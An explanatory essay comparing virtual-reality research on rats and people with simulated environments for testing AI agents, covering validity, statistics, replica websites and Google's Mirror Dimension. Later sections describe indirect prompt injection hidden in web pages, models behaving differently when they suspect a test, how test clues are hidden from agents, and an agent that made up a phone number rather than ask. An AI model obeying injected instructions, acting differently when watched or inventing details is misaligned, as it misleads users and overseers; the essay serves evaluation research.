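Two other groups got better results by letting the animal turn. In *Engagement of neural circuits underlying 2D spatial navigation* (2014), Aronov and Tank used a harness that let rats rotate their whole bodies, and 53% of 2,093 cells of the main hippocampal type behaved as place cells in an open virtual arena. Aghajan and colleagues replied that a rat that turns also changes its direction relative to the real laboratory, whose sounds and smells could supply the missing pairing. But Aronov and Tank had rotated the virtual scene relative to the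 laboratory, one full turn every half hour. For 79% of the place cells, firing carried significantly more information about the virtual location than the real one, and the reverse was true of only 0.3%. Stray cues from the room therefore can't account for most of the map, though the pairing of felt turns with seen turns still might.

Even when the animals could turn, the brain's map had a different scale in virtual environments. Grid cells, found in a neighbouring region, fire at points that form a regular lattice across the floor. In Aronov and Tank's virtual arena, these points were about 2.5 times as far apart as other researchers had reported in real rooms. Chen, King and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial cell firing during virtual navigation of open arenas by head-restrained mice*, compared the two settings more directly by recording the same mouse cells in both. In the virtual setting,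 the grid spacing was 1.42 times as large as in the real one, and the area in which a place cell fired was 1.44 times as large.

Later work supports the emphasis on local cues. *Hippocampal-dependent navigation in head-fixed mice using a floating real-world environment* reports an experiment that held the mouse's head still, as in many virtual reality systems, but used a physical maze floating on air. Place cells appeared even without distant visual landmarks.

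Testing only in a virtual environment can also lead researchers to misclassify neurons. Casali, Shipley and colleagues (2019), in *Entorhinal Neurons Exhibit Cue Locking in Rodent VR*, found cells that fired at regular intervals along a virtual track with evenly spaced landmarks, much as grid cells would. Many of these cells did not fire in a grid pattern when the mice explored a real open space.

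These findings complicate comparisons between species. According to *Evaluating place cell detection methods in Rats and Humans*, most rat recordings are made in physical environments, while human recordings typically come from hospital patients playing something like a video game on a screen. Some of the apparent difference between rats and people may therefore come from comparing real environments with virtual ones.

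### Distance, movement and sickness in people

People wearing headsets tend to underestimate distances. They did so by as much as 50% in some of the experiments reviewed in *Perceiving distance in virtual reality*, though the error is smaller with newer equipment. Martarelli and colleagues cite a 2013 review in which people judged distances at about 74% of their modelled length, and a 2020 experiment that found no difference between real and virtual settings.

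One suspected cause is a conflict between how the eyes turn inward and how their lenses focus when looking at something nearby. In a headset, the eyes turn inward to suit the virtual object's apparent distance, but the lenses must stay focused at a fixed distance set by the display. *Familiar size affects perception differently in virtual reality and the real world* found that an object's usual size and its displayed size influence perception differently in the two settings, and identifies this conflict as the obvious difference between them. Other factors may also contribute, since the underlying causes remain poorly understood.

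Researchers can mistake an error in perception for a finding about behaviour. Suppose a psychologist measures how close people will stand to a virtual stranger, and one participant wants to stay one metre away. If distances look 26% shorter than they are, the participant will stop at about 1.35 metres (1 / 0.74). The psychologist might conclude that the stranger made the participant uneasy, when the participant had only misjudged the distance.

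Walking, as well as seeing, affects how well people remember locations. In *Improved spatial memory for physical versus virtual navigation*, people did better on the same memory task when they physically walked than when they moved through a virtual environment. This fits the animal results, but walking adds several kinds of information at once, and the comparison alone doesn't show which of them helped. Similar scores would not show that people navigated the same way in both settings, because people who have to stay still use different strategies to make up for the missing movement, according to *Navigation in Real-World Environments*.

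More realistic graphics remove some differences between virtual and real behaviour. Martarelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which people stood in a virtual copy of a real room. They swayed as they did in the real room when the copy was photorealistic, but not when it was abstract.

Cybersickness is harder to remove. The most popular explanation is that the eyes sense movement that the inner ear and muscles do not. A rival theory is that people get sick when they can't keep their posture stable. Neither explains all the observations. Modern headsets may do less lasting harm than people once feared. After 50 children aged four to ten played a flying game for two half-hour sessions, tests found no significant change in their eyesight, depth perception or balance.

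When sick participants drop out, the remaining sample may no longer represent the people the study was meant to describe. Suppose 30 of 100 participants habitually turn their heads fast, and half of these drop out compared with a tenth of the others. The 78 who finish include 15 fast turners, or 19% instead of 30%. If fast turners notice hazards sooner, the study will underestimate how quickly people notice hazards, and researchers could not detect the error from the data of the 78 alone. They can partly guard against this by reporting how many people left, when they left and how they had behaved until then.

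### Absolute and relative validity

Driving-simulator researchers say a simulator has *absolute validity* if its measurements match those from the road, and *relative validity* if it only gets the order or direction of differences right.

In an invented example, rumble strips before a junction cut the average speed from 60 to 50 kilometres an hour on a real road, and from 52 to 46 in a simulator. The strips slow people down in both settings, so the simulator has relative validity, which is enough to decide whether strips are better than none. Predicting actual speeds requires absolute validity, which this simulator lacks: the reduction is 6 kilometres an hour instead of 10. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, an engineer who used the simulator's final speed would underestimate the braking distance by about 15% (46² / 50² ≈ 0.85).

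When a mouse moves, the electrical activity of its hippocampus rises and falls several times a second, a pattern called the theta rhythm. Chen and colleagues found that the rhythm sped up as mice ran faster both in a real arena and in virtual reality, but in virtual reality it sped up less for the same increase in running speed. The simulation reproduced the direction of the effect but not its size. Ravassard and colleagues, who used a harness that did not let the animal turn, found that running speed and theta frequency were related in 85% of their recordings on the real track, but the relationship disappeared on the virtual one. For this measure, their system lacked even relative validity.

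Other measures from these animals were similar in the virtual and real environments. In the mice, the firing rates of place and grid cells rose with running speed about equally in both settings. In the rats on the track, the timing of each cell's firing within the theta rhythm was intact. Calling a simulator valid therefore makes little sense without naming the measure. Validity may also change with the headset, harness or task.

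The copied shops in the first section show the same pattern. The agent succeeded at finding the returns policy more often in the copies than in the real shops, but in both it succeeded less often at this than at filtering products. Results from the copies would therefore have been enough to choose which of the two tasks to improve first.

### When nobody will be hurt

Participants in a virtual emergency know that no one will suffer for their mistakes. Higher display resolution or a better treadmill won't change that, so it needs separate treatment. The trolley experiments showed that people often choose differently in a headset than on paper, but they didn't compare either set of choices with behaviour in a real event.

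In the footbridge study reported in *Virtual Morality: Transitioning from Moral Judgment to Moral Action?* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016), 63% pushed the man in the virtual environment, but only 10% endorsed pushing him. Only 10% also said yes when asked whether they would push him themselves. The gap is therefore not just between approving of an act and being willing to do it, because stated willingness differed from the virtual behaviour as much as approval did.

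*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) came closer to a real dilemma by using animals. Each student entered a laboratory with two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter explained that a very painful but non-lethal shock would hit the five mice when a 20-second timer ran out, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students did not know that. Another 83 students only read a description of the situation and said what they would do.

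Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 84% redirected the shock, compared with 66% of those who imagined it. People were again more willing to harm one for the sake of several when they acted than when they answered a question. Bostyn and colleagues take this as support for the virtual reality results, but the support is only indirect, because the mouse experiment had no virtual version and redirecting a shock between cages is very different from pushing a man off a bridge. They also cite an experiment in which people were more willing to hurt others for money in reality than in a hypothetical version, which suggests that making a real decision can make people more selfish as well as more concerned with the greater number.

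It is unclear how real the dilemma felt to the students. Asked afterwards how sure they had been that no shock would come, they answered 55% on average. Bostyn and colleagues consider the set-up convincing because only 12 students were completely certain, and most of those still felt uncomfortable. Accounting for scepticism did not change the results. The students may also have overstated their doubts, because they gave these ratings in the same debriefing that revealed the trick. Even so, the experiment compares an imagined harm with one that the students only partly believed would happen.

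The second finding drew more criticism. All the students had filled in a questionnaire with ten written dilemmas. Those who favoured sacrificing one to save several were more likely to say they would press the button in the imagined mouse dilemma, but the questionnaire did not significantly predict who pressed it in the laboratory. Evans and Brandt objected that a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not show that the groups differ. They tested the difference directly and found it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accepted the point but added that the study was too small for that test to be conclusive. Timing may also have contributed, because the students in the imagined version answered it straight after the questionnaire, when it was easy to be consistent, while the others went to the laboratory one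 or two weeks later.

A much larger follow-up, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, used human victims and real shocks. The researchers told 794 participants that two people would receive a painful shock unless the participant chose a third person to receive it instead. Answers to written dilemmas moderately predicted what people did, which weakens the earlier conclusion that such answers predict little. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

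The participants watched the shocks and then faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Bostyn adds that the first choice did not predict the second, which is compatible with that switching rate. If 80% of people redirected the shock each time, two unrelated choices would differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A written dilemma that people answer once can't reveal this concern with sharing the pain, because it has no earlier round.

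Each of these designs makes one part of the trolley dilemma real but changes another. In 2018, Bostyn and colleagues ruled out human victims because they would have to volunteer, unlike the victims in the trolley dilemma. The follow-up used real shocks on human victims, who were working with the researchers and had agreed to be shocked. Researchers can also make consequences real with money or food. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford point out that they had compared real and hypothetical dilemmas years before the mouse study. In one of their experiments, participants' decisions affected which children received donated meals. Bostyn and Roets reply that the meals would not have existed without the experiment, and that the children were on another continent and would eat them weeks later.

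### What participants think the experimenter wants

*Demand characteristics* are features of an experiment that lead participants to guess what the experimenter expects and act on that guess. This problem is separate from participants knowing that nobody will be hurt. A student could fully believe the shock is real and still press the button because the setup, with its countdown and watching experimenter, suggests that they are supposed to.

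Bostyn and colleagues anticipated that participants might guess the experiment was about obedience, since most psychology students have heard of Milgram. The briefing therefore said that it was not, and that participants should do whatever they felt was most appropriate. However, it also told them that they were about to make a real-life ethical decision, which may have led some to choose the option they would find easiest to defend afterwards.

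Virtual reality is especially prone to this problem because people who find themselves beside a forking railway track can guess that they are supposed to react. One way to check for it is to vary how much participants know beforehand. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a virtual trolley experiment in which 60 participants received an explanation of the situation and 59 did not. Overall, 81.5% sacrificed the one person, with no significant difference between the groups. Advance explanations seem to matter little in this dilemma, although participants can infer a good deal from the scene itself.

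Another check is to measure involuntary behaviour, such as the hesitation before a shock in the virtual Milgram study, or contagious yawning. People yawn when they see others yawn, but less so when somebody is watching them. *What can virtual reality tell us about real-world psychology?* (Matthews, 2019) describes an experiment by the psychologist Alan Kingstone and colleagues in which virtual onlookers did not inhibit yawning. A real researcher in the room did, even though the participants could neither see nor hear the researcher through the headset.

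Not all involuntary reactions in virtual environments are lifelike. Kingstone notes that people lowered into a virtual sea in a diving cage seem truly afraid of the sharks but never think to hold their breath. Signs of fear in a simulation, such as a racing heart, are therefore weak evidence that the rest of a person's behaviour will be realistic.

### Distress in a convincing simulation

Researchers often turn to simulation because the real event would be unethical, but simulation removes only some of the harm. Matthews describes a virtual "Room 101" that the psychologist Cade McCall built to study how people cope with anxiety. The room fills with giant spiders, blood spatters the walls and the floor collapses piece by piece into a pit. McCall says doing this physically would be "grossly unethical". The headset removes the danger of falling or being bitten, but not the fear that the experiment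 is designed to produce.

The university's animal-testing board decided that the mouse experiment did not need its formal approval, since nobody would harm the mice. The psychology department's ethics board had to approve it because it would deceive the students and probably distress them. The students rated their discomfort at an average of 5.3 on a seven-point scale. Of these students, 59 chose the maximum, and one left on seeing the equipment. Bostyn and colleagues had told everyone that they could stop at any time and still receive full course credit. A second experimenter debriefed each student immediately afterwards.

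Colman and colleagues object to the deception, partly because it may make people suspicious of future experiments, and suggest that suspicion may have affected this one too. Bostyn and Roets concede the first risk but not the second. They argue that whether participants believe in a set-up depends on how plausible it looks, and that delivering real shocks after the timer ran out could not have changed what anyone believed beforehand. That seems right for a single experiment, but it is less reassuring for a laboratory that recruits from the same pool of students every year.

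Virtual reality normally avoids deception, because participants know that the scene is artificial and can take off the headset. This knowledge protects them, but it is also one reason they may behave differently than in real life. A technique that Matthews calls "substitutional reality" removes some of this knowledge. The neuroscientist Anil Seth and colleagues give participants a headset that shows the room around them through live cameras, then switch, without the participants noticing, to a recording of the same room, to which they can add things that aren't there. This is a clever way to study perception when the additions are harmless, but adding the contents of Room 101 would deceive people into believing they were in danger, and consent to wear a headset would not cover that.

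## Deciding what a test must show and which parts need to be realistic

The virtual track for rats was a good substitute for a real one on some measures but useless on others. The same applies to a simulated office or shop for an AI agent, so its designer has to start with the claim the test should support. Four claims are common: that an agent can do something at all, that it tends to do something, that it will misbehave at a certain rate in real use, and that it is better than another agent.

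### Four claims about an agent

One success is enough to show what an agent *can* do, even if nobody can reproduce the run exactly. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) told an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, using real accounts and Apple's real review process. People could step in when something unrelated to the tested ability blocked the agent. They did so four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash, and once because the agent had lost track of its login details. Apple approved the app after ten days. The run shows that the task is feasible but is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues add that such tests can't rank agents, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do.

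*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. Ordinary scores mix the two. For example, a system with strong communication skills but little inclination to manipulate will do worse at persuasion than its skills suggest (*Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, 2026). The web agents that reached the last confirmation button on live sites but did not press it may have been unable to finish or may have held back, and the benchmark counted both as failure.

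*PropensityBench* (2025) separates choice from ability by giving every model mock tools that simulate a dangerous capability. Any model can call the tools, so the results reflect which models choose to. The tools only have to look as if they work. During the test, messages put the model under growing pressure to complete its task, and the tester needs enough control to run the same scenario with and without that pressure.

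How *often* an agent will misbehave in use depends on its tendency in each situation and on how common that situation is:

rate in use = Σ<sub>s</sub> P(situation *s*) × P(misbehaviour in *s*)

Suppose an agent reveals a customer's address in 20% of conversations with callers who pretend to be the customer's spouse, and never otherwise. If one caller in 1,000 does this, the agent will reveal an address in about one conversation in 5,000. A tester can measure the 20% rate with a few dozen runs in a mock call centre, but needs records of real use to find out how often such callers appear. A tester who sampled only ordinary conversations would need about 15,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once.

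The mix of situations also changes over time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which covers agents that interact with other organisations' agents, warns that evaluations based on past data become outdated in open settings. It concludes that the less a company knows about the conditions of use, the more it must rely on tests of capability. For example, a company that can't forecast how often its agent will leak addresses can still check whether the agent has access to them.

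The fourth claim, that one agent is *better* than another, is ambiguous until the tester says what counts as the agent. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *“LLM Agent Performance” Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, imagine two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same harness with the same tools, budget and grader, the gap supports a claim about the models, though only for that set-up. If each ran in its own custom harness, the gap is between two complete products, and the scores don't show how much of it is due to the model. A company choosing which agent to buy should therefore let each supplier use its own harness, while a developer choosing between two models should hold the harness fixed. To test robustness, a tester can change the conditions, for instance from stored web pages to the live web, and check whether the gap persists.

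Zhu and colleagues respond to the objection that sandboxes sacrifice ecological validity. They argue that a fair comparison requires matched conditions, which can include the live web if both agents face the same range of tasks, access rules, grader and budget. Matching conditions works for ranking agents, but it doesn't help estimate how often they misbehave, because matched conditions can still differ from real use.

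### From a sandbox result to a claim about deployment

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, separate a *local claim*, about what happened in the sandbox, from a *deployment claim*, about what will happen in use. They grade the evidence from a sandbox on fifteen dimensions, including reproducibility, timing, containment of harm and measured agreement with the real setting. Each grade is strong, moderate, weak or absent. A deployment claim *D* can then be no stronger than the lowest grade *e*(*d*) among the dimensions it depends on:

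*L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), over every dimension *d* that *D* needs

One of their cases is an agent that does well in WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites, and ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tools that keep track of their state. These results support the local claim that the agent completes these tasks with the powers it had in the sandbox, but not the broader claim that it is safe to use with real accounts. The records of its actions and the repeatability of the runs can be strong evidence, but nothing in the test shows that permission controls would contain an agent with access to a real account. The evidence on permission controls is therefore graded "absent", and so is the broader claim as a whole. Ten thousand more runs would not change this, because they would only improve a dimension that is already strong.

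The rule is most useful for finding what to measure next. It does not give a probability of harm, and its result depends on which dimensions the tester considers necessary. Singh and colleagues require testers to justify that choice in writing, based on the possible hazards, and forbid them from dropping a dimension because its grade is inconvenient. The choice is still a judgement, so two careful testers could reach different grades.

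### Five parts of realism and their costs

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adopts a scheme from robotics in which a simulation can differ from reality in four places: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the environment responds, and what counts as success. A test is easier to plan in terms of the parts that each take separate effort to make realistic: the task, the tools and their state, the people, the consequences and the duration.

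**Task.** Real users make typing errors, leave things out and write in many languages. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5's error rate in calling tools rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when the instructions were in Chinese instead of English, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often chose the right tool but filled in values in the user's language where the software expected English. Translating instructions adds realism at low cost and keeps the test fully repeatable. New tasks cost more. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry that builds training environments for AI models, report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. Customers' own requests are the most realistic source, but they contain personal details that the tester has to remove or get permission to use.

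**Tools and their state.** The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging service, at around $300,000. Another complained that most people use AI to produce buggy, useless clones. Simple sites can cost far less, such as the $60 synthetic shops.

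Tests on copies are highly repeatable, and some kinds of realism give the tester more control. *WAREX* (2025) adds faults to existing benchmarks, which otherwise assume perfectly working websites and a stable network, and agents that had done well did much worse with the faults added. A tester can switch such faults on and off, which is impossible on a live site. Studying how agents cope with change is also slow on the live web. *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that meaningful changes to websites take a long time and would require repeated experiments. Copying real contents raises privacy problems, since a real mailbox is full of other people's letters, but an invented mailbox takes work to keep consistent.

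**People.** In a customer-service test, a language model can play the customer cheaply and without exposing anyone's data. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) distinguishes two problems with this approach. The simulated customer may behave differently from a human, such as by being more polite or wordy, and the automatic grade may differ from a human's judgment of the service. Human testers avoid the first problem and can help with the second, but they must be paid and consent to being recorded, and their conversations can't be repeated exactly.

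**Consequences.** Real consequences affect people outside the test and are hard to undo. In the App Store test, Apple's form asked for a phone number, and the agent made one up instead of asking. The researchers discovered this only later in the logs. They had stopped their rehearsals before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers, and they told Apple about the experiment four weeks before publishing it. Singh and colleagues list direct harm and loss of privacy as drawbacks of supervised trials in real conditions. Mock tools like those in *PropensityBench* avoid both, and the tester can reset them after every run.

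**Duration.** The App Store test cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and the rest on checking the status of Apple's review for ten days. A simulated reviewer could have answered within a minute and saved almost all of this money. But during the wait, the agent lost track of its login details. It also started, without prompting, handing the status checks to helper agents and keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. A shorter test would probably have missed both changes in behaviour. A long test also takes more days, so the tester can repeat it less often.

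### A biased replica or a short live test

Suppose an agent fails 10% of its tasks in real use, but the tester does not know this rate. A fixed replica allows 200 runs but adds 5 percentage points to the failure rate. Live testing has no such bias, but the budget allows only 50 runs.

Even without bias, the failure rate measured in a small sample varies from one sample to the next. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula for the *standard error* of this rate, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the failure rate and *n* is the number of independent runs. With *p* = 0.1, the standard error is √(0.09/200), or about 2.1 percentage points, for 200 runs in the replica and √(0.09/50), or about 4.2 percentage points, for 50 live runs.

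Bias and scatter are unrelated, so their squares add, and the tester's typical error (the root mean square error) is √(bias² + standard error²). For the replica this is √(5² + 2.1²), or about 5.4 points. Live testing has no bias, so its typical error is its standard error, 4.2 points. Strictly, the replica's standard error should be calculated from its own failure rate of 15%, which raises its typical error to 5.6 points.

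Live testing therefore gives the better estimate with a quarter of the runs. Extra runs on the replica would hardly help, because they reduce the scatter but not the bias. Even with unlimited runs, the replica's error would stay at 5 points, and 37 live runs would have a smaller error than that. The replica would give the better estimate if its bias were below about 3.7 points.

A tester may instead want to know which of two agents fails less often, when both fail about 10% of the time. If the replica adds 5 points to each failure rate, subtracting one result from the other removes the bias. The standard errors again combine by adding squares, so the standard error of the difference is √(2.1² + 2.1²), or about 3 points, on the replica and √(4.2² + 4.2²), or about 6 points, live. The replica's estimate is therefore twice as precise, and a simulator with only relative validity is enough for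 this comparison.

| Typical error, in percentage points | Replica, 200 runs per agent | Live, 50 runs per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of one agent | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Difference between two agents, same bias in both | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Difference, bias of 5 points in one agent only | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Difference, biases of 5 points in opposite directions | 10.4 | 6.0 |

In the last two rows, the agents do not share the bias. The remaining error depends on the difference between their biases, and the replica loses its advantage once they differ by more than about 5.2 points. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) derives a general version of this result, in which a simulator can be badly wrong about every agent and still rank them correctly.

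Published results contain biases that agents did not share. *WebChoreArena* (2025) tested three models on replica websites and on 70 tasks on real ones:

| Model | Success on replicas | Success on real sites | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% | −2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% | +12.5 |
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% | +16.9 |

The models rank in the same order in both settings, but the two stronger models scored higher on the replicas than on the real sites, while the weakest did not. Some of this may come from the tasks, which differed between the two settings. The order of the top two is also uncertain. On the real sites, GPT-5 completed 22 tasks and Gemini 17, a gap of 7.1 percentage points. If each model tried each task once, the standard error of that gap, calculated as above, is larger than the gap, at about 7.6 points.

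Bias can also arise when the model playing the user and the model being tested come from the same family. In *EIBench* (2026), which tests how well models handle a user's emotions, two models took turns playing the user, and each gave a higher score to the model from its own family. With the tested models from those two families removed, the two rankings agreed closely (a correlation of 0.93).

It would help to know in advance which agents will share a bias, and Ariq and Ahmad expected closely related ones to do so. They used a physics simulator as the real setting and ranked 45 control programs for each of two simulated bodies in a learned imitation of it. For one body, the imitation put 4.4% of pairs from the same training run in the wrong order, compared with 19.1% of pairs from runs with different random starting points. For the other body, related programs did not share more of the bias,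 so the rule is not reliable. When some programs were trained further inside the imitation, their performance in the real setting fell. Developers use the same kinds of replica to train agents and to benchmark them, so a similar problem could arise there. A replica may overstate the performance of an agent trained on it more than that of a rival that was not.

The calculation also assumes that all runs are independent. Ten attempts at each of 20 tasks provide less information than one attempt at each of 200 tasks, because an agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again. In real benchmarks with related questions, Miller found that the correct standard error could be more than three times the one that assumes independence, which would eliminate the replica's advantage. Giving both agents the same tasks and comparing them task by task reduces the standard error. In one of Miller's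 examples, it removes a third of the variance. The gain may be smaller for agents that take many steps. Ariq and Ahmad started pairs of programs from identical states to measure the imitation's errors more precisely, but this changed the scatter by less than 3%, apparently because the programs soon diverged.

Fifty live runs are also too few for the usual error bars, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using with fewer than a few hundred data points. In this example, about one in nine live tests would produce two failures or fewer. With two failures, the standard 95% interval runs from −1.4% to 9.4%, which includes impossible negative rates and excludes the true rate of 10%. A tester can avoid the negative rates by using an interval designed for small counts, or can combine live and replica testing by using some live runs to estimate the replica's bias.

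### What carries over from virtual reality

The parallel is closest in experimental design, where people testing agents can also change one feature at a time and must also judge validity separately for each measure.

In some ways, an agent is easier to place in a simulation than a person is. A headset replaces what people see and hear, but not what their bodies feel. According to Liu and colleagues, an agent's observations consist of the user's request, the descriptions of its tools and the feedback from its environment, and a tester can replace all of them. A text-based agent has no bodily sensations that could conflict with the scene, so it doesn't experience cybersickness or the conflict between eye and lens. However, the tester can't replace what the model learned in training, which may include how a real shop's pages behave and descriptions of tests like this one.

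The tester can also return an agent to exactly the same state and present the same dilemma with and without a warning that the scene is artificial. People can't be reset this way because they can't forget a warning they have heard. But a thousand runs of one model are more like a thousand sessions with one volunteer than a sample of a thousand people, so they provide little evidence about other models.

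Human volunteers normally know that they are in an experiment, have agreed to it and can leave. An agent usually isn't told that it is in one, and can judge whether anyone could get hurt only from its input and training. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that it was being evaluated. They reasoned that a capable model might guess anyway, and that an agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so whether or not it knows about the test. They consider this knowledge a problem mainly for alignment tests, in which a model might behave better because someone is watching.

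The briefing may still have affected the result. In it, the researchers told the agent that they would judge it on how much avoidable help it needed, and they suspect this encouraged it to invent the phone number. In an experiment with people, psychologists would call that a demand characteristic.

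## Building the websites, files and tools the agent acts on

There are three main ways to build the websites, files and tools for an agent test. The tester can run a working copy of the software, have a language model generate the software's replies, or play back material recorded from real use.

| Method | What the tester controls | What it tends to get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy | The starting state and the content | It lacks features and data that nobody copied |
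| Invented replies | Any tool or rare event that the tester can describe | Replies contradict each other or differ from what the real tool would return |
| Recorded material | The exact content of each reply | It has no reply to an action nobody recorded, and it becomes outdated |

Newer environments often combine the methods, for instance by playing back a recorded reply where one exists and inventing one where it doesn't.

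### Working copies of websites

Early test websites were often much simpler than real ones. Others consisted of stored pages, so an agent could visit only what somebody had saved. For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built a working shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and a site for managing an online store. They added a map, an offline copy of Wikipedia and some user manuals. They chose the types of site by sorting about 200 examples from their own browsing histories. This is a small version of Brunswik's sampling of situations, drawn only from the habits of a few computer scientists.

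Most of the realism comes from reusing real software and data. The code-sharing site runs GitLab, the same program as the real site, and the shop runs on an existing e-commerce program and holds about 90,000 products from real online shops. Because a complete program handles every click, an order placed on one page appears in the order history without anyone scripting it. The agent starts logged in as a customer with more than 35 orders over two years, so it can look up, for example, when that customer last bought shampoo.

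Each site and its database are in a Docker image, which contains everything needed to run them on another computer. To reset a site, the tester deletes the running copy and starts a new one from the image, which takes from a few seconds to a minute. In 2023, the best agent, based on GPT-4, completed 14% of the 812 tasks, while people completed 78%.

A real user would soon notice the copies' limits. The map covers only the north-eastern United States, and the copy of Wikipedia ends in May 2023. The instructions for the first agents also mentioned a page listing the account names and passwords for all the sites. This is convenient for testers, but no real customer has such a page, and a current model could easily take it as a sign of a test.

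### Google's Mirror Dimension

In November 2026, Google's Chrome security team described, in *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, a much larger environment that it had designed to remove such signs. The team uses it to test auto browse, a Chrome feature in which an agent visits websites and fills in forms for the user. The environment contains thousands of simulated websites, including shops, social media feeds and recipe sites. The team wanted to avoid evaluation awareness, because a model that suspects it is being tested may act differently.

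The first clue to remove was the web address. A user might ask the agent to download a podcast from their YouTube account without giving an address. If all the simulated sites were on one test domain, the agent would end up at an address containing something like "fake-sandbox-sites" (Google's example). Telling the agent to go to that address also made models suspect a test. In Mirror Dimension, the agent therefore requests YouTube's real address, using a version of Chrome with no visible window. Chrome runs in an isolated sandbox, which intercepts the request before it reaches the internet and passes it to a proxy, a local program that returns the simulated site. The agent sees YouTube's usual address but cannot delete or buy anything real.

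This interception would normally produce another clue, because the proxy cannot prove that it is YouTube. When a browser opens a secure connection, the site must present a certificate for its address, signed by an authority the browser trusts. The proxy has no such certificate, so Chrome would treat it as an impostor and show an error. Switching off encryption would produce a "Not Secure" warning instead. The engineers therefore created their own certificate authority and installed it in the sandboxed browser as a trusted one. The proxy issues certificates signed by that authority as needed, and Chrome accepts them. An outside attacker would need administrator access to an ordinary user's computer to do the same.

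The browser accepts the certificate, but an agent with other tools could examine it and see that an unfamiliar authority had signed it. According to Infobae's *Qué es la “dimensión espejo” de Google* (2026), Google says the agents in these tests have no cyber capabilities, so this may not matter yet. It would matter more for coding agents, which usually have a terminal. Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome’s AI agents* (2026) reports that the engineers think the same design could work for coding agents.

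A site with dead buttons or unfinished pages would be a third clue. The engineers use agents to avoid building thousands of sites by hand. A person describes what users should be able to do on a site, and a research agent turns this into a specification. The specification for a shop might include product filters, a basket that keeps its contents, discount codes and a checkout with several steps. A builder agent then writes the code. Critic agents open the site in Chrome, look at screenshots, click and type, and report problems such as forms that accept invalid entries or layouts that break on a small screen. The builder fixes these problems and the critics check again, because a fix can introduce a new fault.

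These checks show that a site works, but not that it behaves like the site it imitates. The copied shops in *ShopGym* worked, yet agents found the returns policy more easily there than in the real shops. Famous sites are especially hard to imitate because the model has probably learned from its training data what they look like. An invented shop avoids this problem, but it still has to be plausible.

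The engineers reset the environment before every run. This also removes a possible clue that the environment is simulated, since a basket still holding items from an earlier run would look strange to an agent that has supposedly just arrived.

The environment's main purpose is to test defences against *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page to make the agent do something the user didn't ask for. The engineers can put these instructions in the visible text, in an image or in the labels that screen readers use, at any step of a task. Mediasat reports that the engineers first selected the attack with a parameter in the page's address, but models often detected the test from this odd detail. The attack's identifier is now in a request header, which is sent with the request for a page but does not appear in the address. The server reads the header and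 inserts the hostile instruction, so the attack itself is the only unusual thing visible to the agent.

Control over the server lets the engineers deliver the same page with and without the instruction. It also makes testing much faster. A security engineer can write and test a few dozen attacks a day by hand, while the automated system produces more than 1,000 variants a day per engineer. These variants probably provide less than 30 times as much evidence, because small variants of one attack are likely to succeed or fail together.

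### Replies invented by a language model

Copying a website or program takes some work even when agents write the code, and many useful tests involve tools that are hard to copy. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues therefore introduced ToolEmu in 2023 with no working software behind its tools. When an agent called a tool, GPT-4 wrote the reply the tool might have given. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that ToolEmu covered 311 tools with 144 test cases, and took about 15 minutes where a real sandbox would have taken about eight hours.

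The tools included bank transfers, patient records, door locks and traffic control. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) explains that the user's instructions in ToolEmu are harmless but omit important information, so the agent can cause damage by making an unjustified assumption. The language model can also set up situations that make a failure more likely. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay someone, the model could invent another person with a similar name, without anyone having to build banking software.

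Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu found to be real-world risks. The remaining 31.2%, which the survey calls a false positive rate, is a share of the reported failures, not of all safe runs. A tester looking for possible failures can have a person review each reported one and discard the false ones. ToolEmu is much less suited to estimating how often failures happen, because it is designed to make difficult situations more common than in real use.

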